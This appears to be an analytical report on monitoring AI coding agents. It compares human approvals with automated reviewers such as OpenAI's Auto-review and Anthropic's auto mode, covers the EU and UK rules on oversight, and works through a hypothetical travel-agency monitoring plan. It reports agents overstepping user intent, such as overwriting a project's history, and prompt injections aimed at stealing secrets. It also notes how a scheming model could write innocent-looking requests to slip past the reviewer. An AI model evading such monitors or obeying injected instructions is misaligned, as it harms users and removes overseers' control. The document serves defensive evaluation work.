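| Synthetic prompt injections aimed at running outside code, stealing secrets or uploading data | 99.3% denied |

The first figure shows that Auto-review rarely blocks requests that users approved. It is weak evidence of safety, because some of those requests may have been harmful. The safety figures come from invented cases because real use at OpenAI included too few dangerous actions to test on.

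Results on invented cases depend on what the designers imagined and what they counted as dangerous. When OpenAI added deletions and data tampering to the prompt-injection cases, the share that Auto-review denied fell to 90.2%. Auto-review allowed most of the rest because it rated them as not serious enough, and OpenAI's researchers often agreed with that rating.

An outside test gave a less favourable result. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack both firms' agents with 72 prompt-injection scenarios, ten times each. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex succeeded 19% of the time with no restrictions and 5.8% with Auto-review. That reduction of about 70% is much smaller than the 99.3% figure suggests, though the attacks were different and some may never have produced a request for Auto-review to judge. OpenAI has since released a new version.

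None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded when the same models ran with permission checks off, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. The test is good evidence that those models resist these attacks, but it provides hardly any evidence of how well auto mode blocks them.

Anthropic has published one test of an automated reviewer on real harmful actions, in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The March 2026 version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 cases in which Claude went beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases include only actions that employees refused or somebody flagged later, so the test omits any harm that nobody noticed. The reviewer also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

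In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user might ask Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, and Claude might overwrite the project's history. Users know whether they meant such an action, so a company could have its automated reviewer ask them whenever an action is dangerous and their instruction doesn't clearly cover it.

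In October 2026, two months after it made auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It mainly cited the trial with 1,053 testers. It also reported that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though those users chose the mode and may have been more productive anyway. Users can still choose manual approval. Auto mode should never allow certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, so a user who wants to take one has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

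Both companies warn against relying too much on these systems. Trębacz and colleagues found cases in which Auto-review could be misled, and say it offers no guarantee. They also say it isn't a defence against scheming, in which a model hides its real aims, because such a model could write an innocent-looking request or do harm inside the sandbox, which Auto-review doesn't check.

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to attack auto mode with synthetic cases, and improvements made after those attacks cut the miss rate from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that 7% is not the miss rate in real use. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it conceded that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. A company with reviewers this careful should test them before it adopts the new default.

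### The case for keeping approvals that catch little

A weak approval can still be worth requiring when a mistake would be rare but extremely damaging and banning the action would prevent too much useful work, as with a hospital's changes to a system that has to keep running. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends always requiring human approval for some kinds of action, however well the agent performs.

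Approvals also establish consent and authority. If a manager has to sign off on payments above $5,000, her approval makes them legitimate, even if she has never refused one. No automated reviewer can supply that authority. But a company can often get it from fewer, clearer decisions. For example, the manager could set a monthly budget and approve only payments that would exceed it. AWS recommends tying such standing permissions to specific commands or resources and making them easy to revoke.

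The argument from responsibility is weaker. Companies may want a named person to answer for each action, but an approval can assign blame to someone who had little control. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article "Moral Crumple Zones" describes this problem. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's version, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its makers. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators took much of the blame even though a light on the control panel had suggested that a stuck-open valve was closed.

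An approval log could do the same to an employee who allowed "npm run analyze" with no way to know what the script did. A company that wants real accountability should record what the screen showed her and hold the people who chose the agent's permissions responsible for that choice. It is fair to hold the employee responsible only if she had the information, time and authority to refuse.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect of them. It also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, since an agency can answer complaints about a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say. Green would instead require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show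 evidence that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt the algorithm.

This adds an option missing from the table, which is not to use the agent for the task. If an agent would be unacceptable without human review, and the review doesn't work, the agent is still unacceptable. Green's argument applies most strongly when an agent makes decisions about other people, such as benefit claimants who can't choose a different agency. It applies less to a programmer whose agent can damage only her own files.

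Despite these objections, a company can keep a weak approval that takes little effort, whether to get consent or to catch an occasional mistake, provided it counts only the measured catch rate in its safety case.

### What the law requires

Two European laws have rules on human review, but many agents fall under neither. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in recruitment, credit scoring and policing, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

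These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that they now start on December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and in August 2028 for other high-risk systems, mainly AI in regulated products. The human oversight duties themselves did not change. The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and complains that the amendment only delayed them.

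Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't set a minimum catch rate or require planted tests. Its use of the word "effectively" suggests that a stop button that reviewers would never use is not enough, and Article 9 requires makers to test high-risk systems against measures they set in advance. The Act doesn't clearly require a company to test its reviewers, but a company whose tests showed that reviewers miss most harmful decisions would probably struggle to argue that its oversight was effective.

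Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as explicit consent, but a person who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene. The article would cover an agent that turns down loan applications, but normally not one that edits a company's code.

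A human approval takes a decision outside Article 22 only if the human has real influence over it. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities say a company can't avoid the rule by fabricating human involvement. The review has to be more than a token gesture. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

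The EU's Court of Justice also looked beyond who formally made the decision in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay, and a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision, but the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

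Neither the guidelines nor the judgment requires a company to measure how often its reviewers catch mistakes. The UK has its own version of the law, and the Information Commissioner's Office's guidance on AI and data protection comes closer by calling for companies to analyse how often and why reviewers accept or reject an AI system's output. If reviewers routinely agree and can't show that they genuinely assessed the cases, the decisions may count as solely automated. Planted tests and records of what reviewers looked at could provide evidence of genuine assessment.

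### A monitoring plan for a travel agency

Suppose a travel agency uses an AI agent to manage bookings. Its 20 employees each cost $36 an hour, or one cent a second, and together they answer 2,000 approval requests each working day. The figures in this example are invented.

| Action | Requests per day | Share harmful | Loss from a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a booking note | 1,500 | 1 in 200 | $5 |
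| Email a customer | 490 | 1 in 500 | $300 |
| Export or delete customer records in bulk | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $200,000 |

Approval requests for edits to **booking notes** don't need a test. Even a perfect reviewer would save only 2.5 cents per request, while reading one takes six seconds, which costs 6 cents. The company drops these requests, which saves two and a half hours of work a day. It first removes them from a random half of tasks and compares the two halves to make sure that nothing else changes. It also keeps every old version of a note, and an auditor checks 50 edits a week. If the agent started to get 5% of edits wrong, the auditor would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one wrong edit in the first week.

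**Bulk exports and deletions** are too rare for planted tests, because even one test a day would make harmful requests look very common. The company instead decides by comparing costs. An employee can do the job herself in ten minutes, for $6, while letting the agent do it without review risks an average loss of $200. Even a reviewer whose time cost nothing would have to catch more than 97% of harmful requests to do better than a block. The company therefore removes the agent's access. Its guess that 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful may be far too high, but the block is still cheaper than allowing everything unless fewer than 1 in 33,000 is harmful.

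**Emails** are the hard case, because the agent has to send them and nobody can unsend them. An employee takes 15 seconds to read one. Expert checks of past answers suggest that employees wrongly refuse about 3% of acceptable emails, and each wrong refusal costs $1 in delay. By the value-per-request formula, approval covers its cost only if employees catch at least 30% of harmful emails.

For each email, the company logs:

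- the customer's request, the agent's earlier steps and the exact email
- what the employee saw, her answer, any reason she gave and how long she took
- what an automated reviewer would have decided, which employees don't see
- what the agent did after a refusal
- the versions of the model, the tools and the permission rules

Each day for 12 weeks, the company plants two harmful emails and two harmless ones that look similar. Some of the harmful ones contain another customer's details, and others go to an address the customer has asked the company by phone to stop using. Each employee sees about six of the 120 harmful emails.

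| | Employees | Automated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful emails stopped | 24 of 120 (20%) | 102 of 120 (85%) |
| Harmful emails that only this reviewer stopped | 4 | 82 |
| Wrong refusals of real emails | 3% | 1% |
| Cost of reviewing an email | 15 cents | 1 cent |
| Value per email | −6 cents | +49 cents |

Employees refused only 5% of the harmless look-alikes, so their answers contained some information. But after accounting for repeated tests of the same people, their catch rate is probably between 11% and 29%, below the 30% they need. If they kept reading every email after the automated reviewer checked it, their four extra catches would be worth about 2 cents per email, while the reading would cost at least 15 cents.

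All four of those emails were going to addresses that customers had asked the company by phone not to use. The company should start recording these requests in the customer's file, where the automated reviewer can check them. Until it does, employees should keep deciding whether to approve emails to anyone who has phoned in the past month.

The company locks the automated reviewer's settings and tests it on new planted emails before relying on the new arrangement. Chatrath and colleagues insist on this step because a rule that looks best on one set of cases often does worse on the next. In their study, 95% of the arrangements chosen with a safety margin passed the second test, compared with 46% of those chosen without one.

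The company also decides in advance which results will lead to which changes:

| Result | Change |
|---|---|
| Employees' catch rate is clearly below 30% | Hand emails to the automated reviewer, and correct the safety case the same day |
| The automated reviewer stops fewer than 75 of 100 planted emails in a week, or a real leak gets through | Let the agent send only fixed templates until the company finds the cause |
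| Employees catch a kind of harmful email that the automated reviewer misses | Ask employees about that kind until the software has the missing information |
| Employees overturn more than a fifth of the automated reviewer's blocks | Have an expert check the blocks, and loosen the rule if most were wrong |
| The agent gets a new model, tool or set of permissions | Repeat the tests before relying on earlier results |

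If the automated reviewer fails, the company does not go back to manual approval, because employees miss four in five harmful emails. The table also omits fast answers. If employees start approving emails in two seconds, the company plants more tests to find out whether they are missing anything.

Changes that tighten control happen automatically, but changes that loosen it require both test results and a named manager's signature. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes the same asymmetry, with a separate level of autonomy for each of an agent's skills. The agency's agent could then lose its freedom to send emails but continue editing booking notes.
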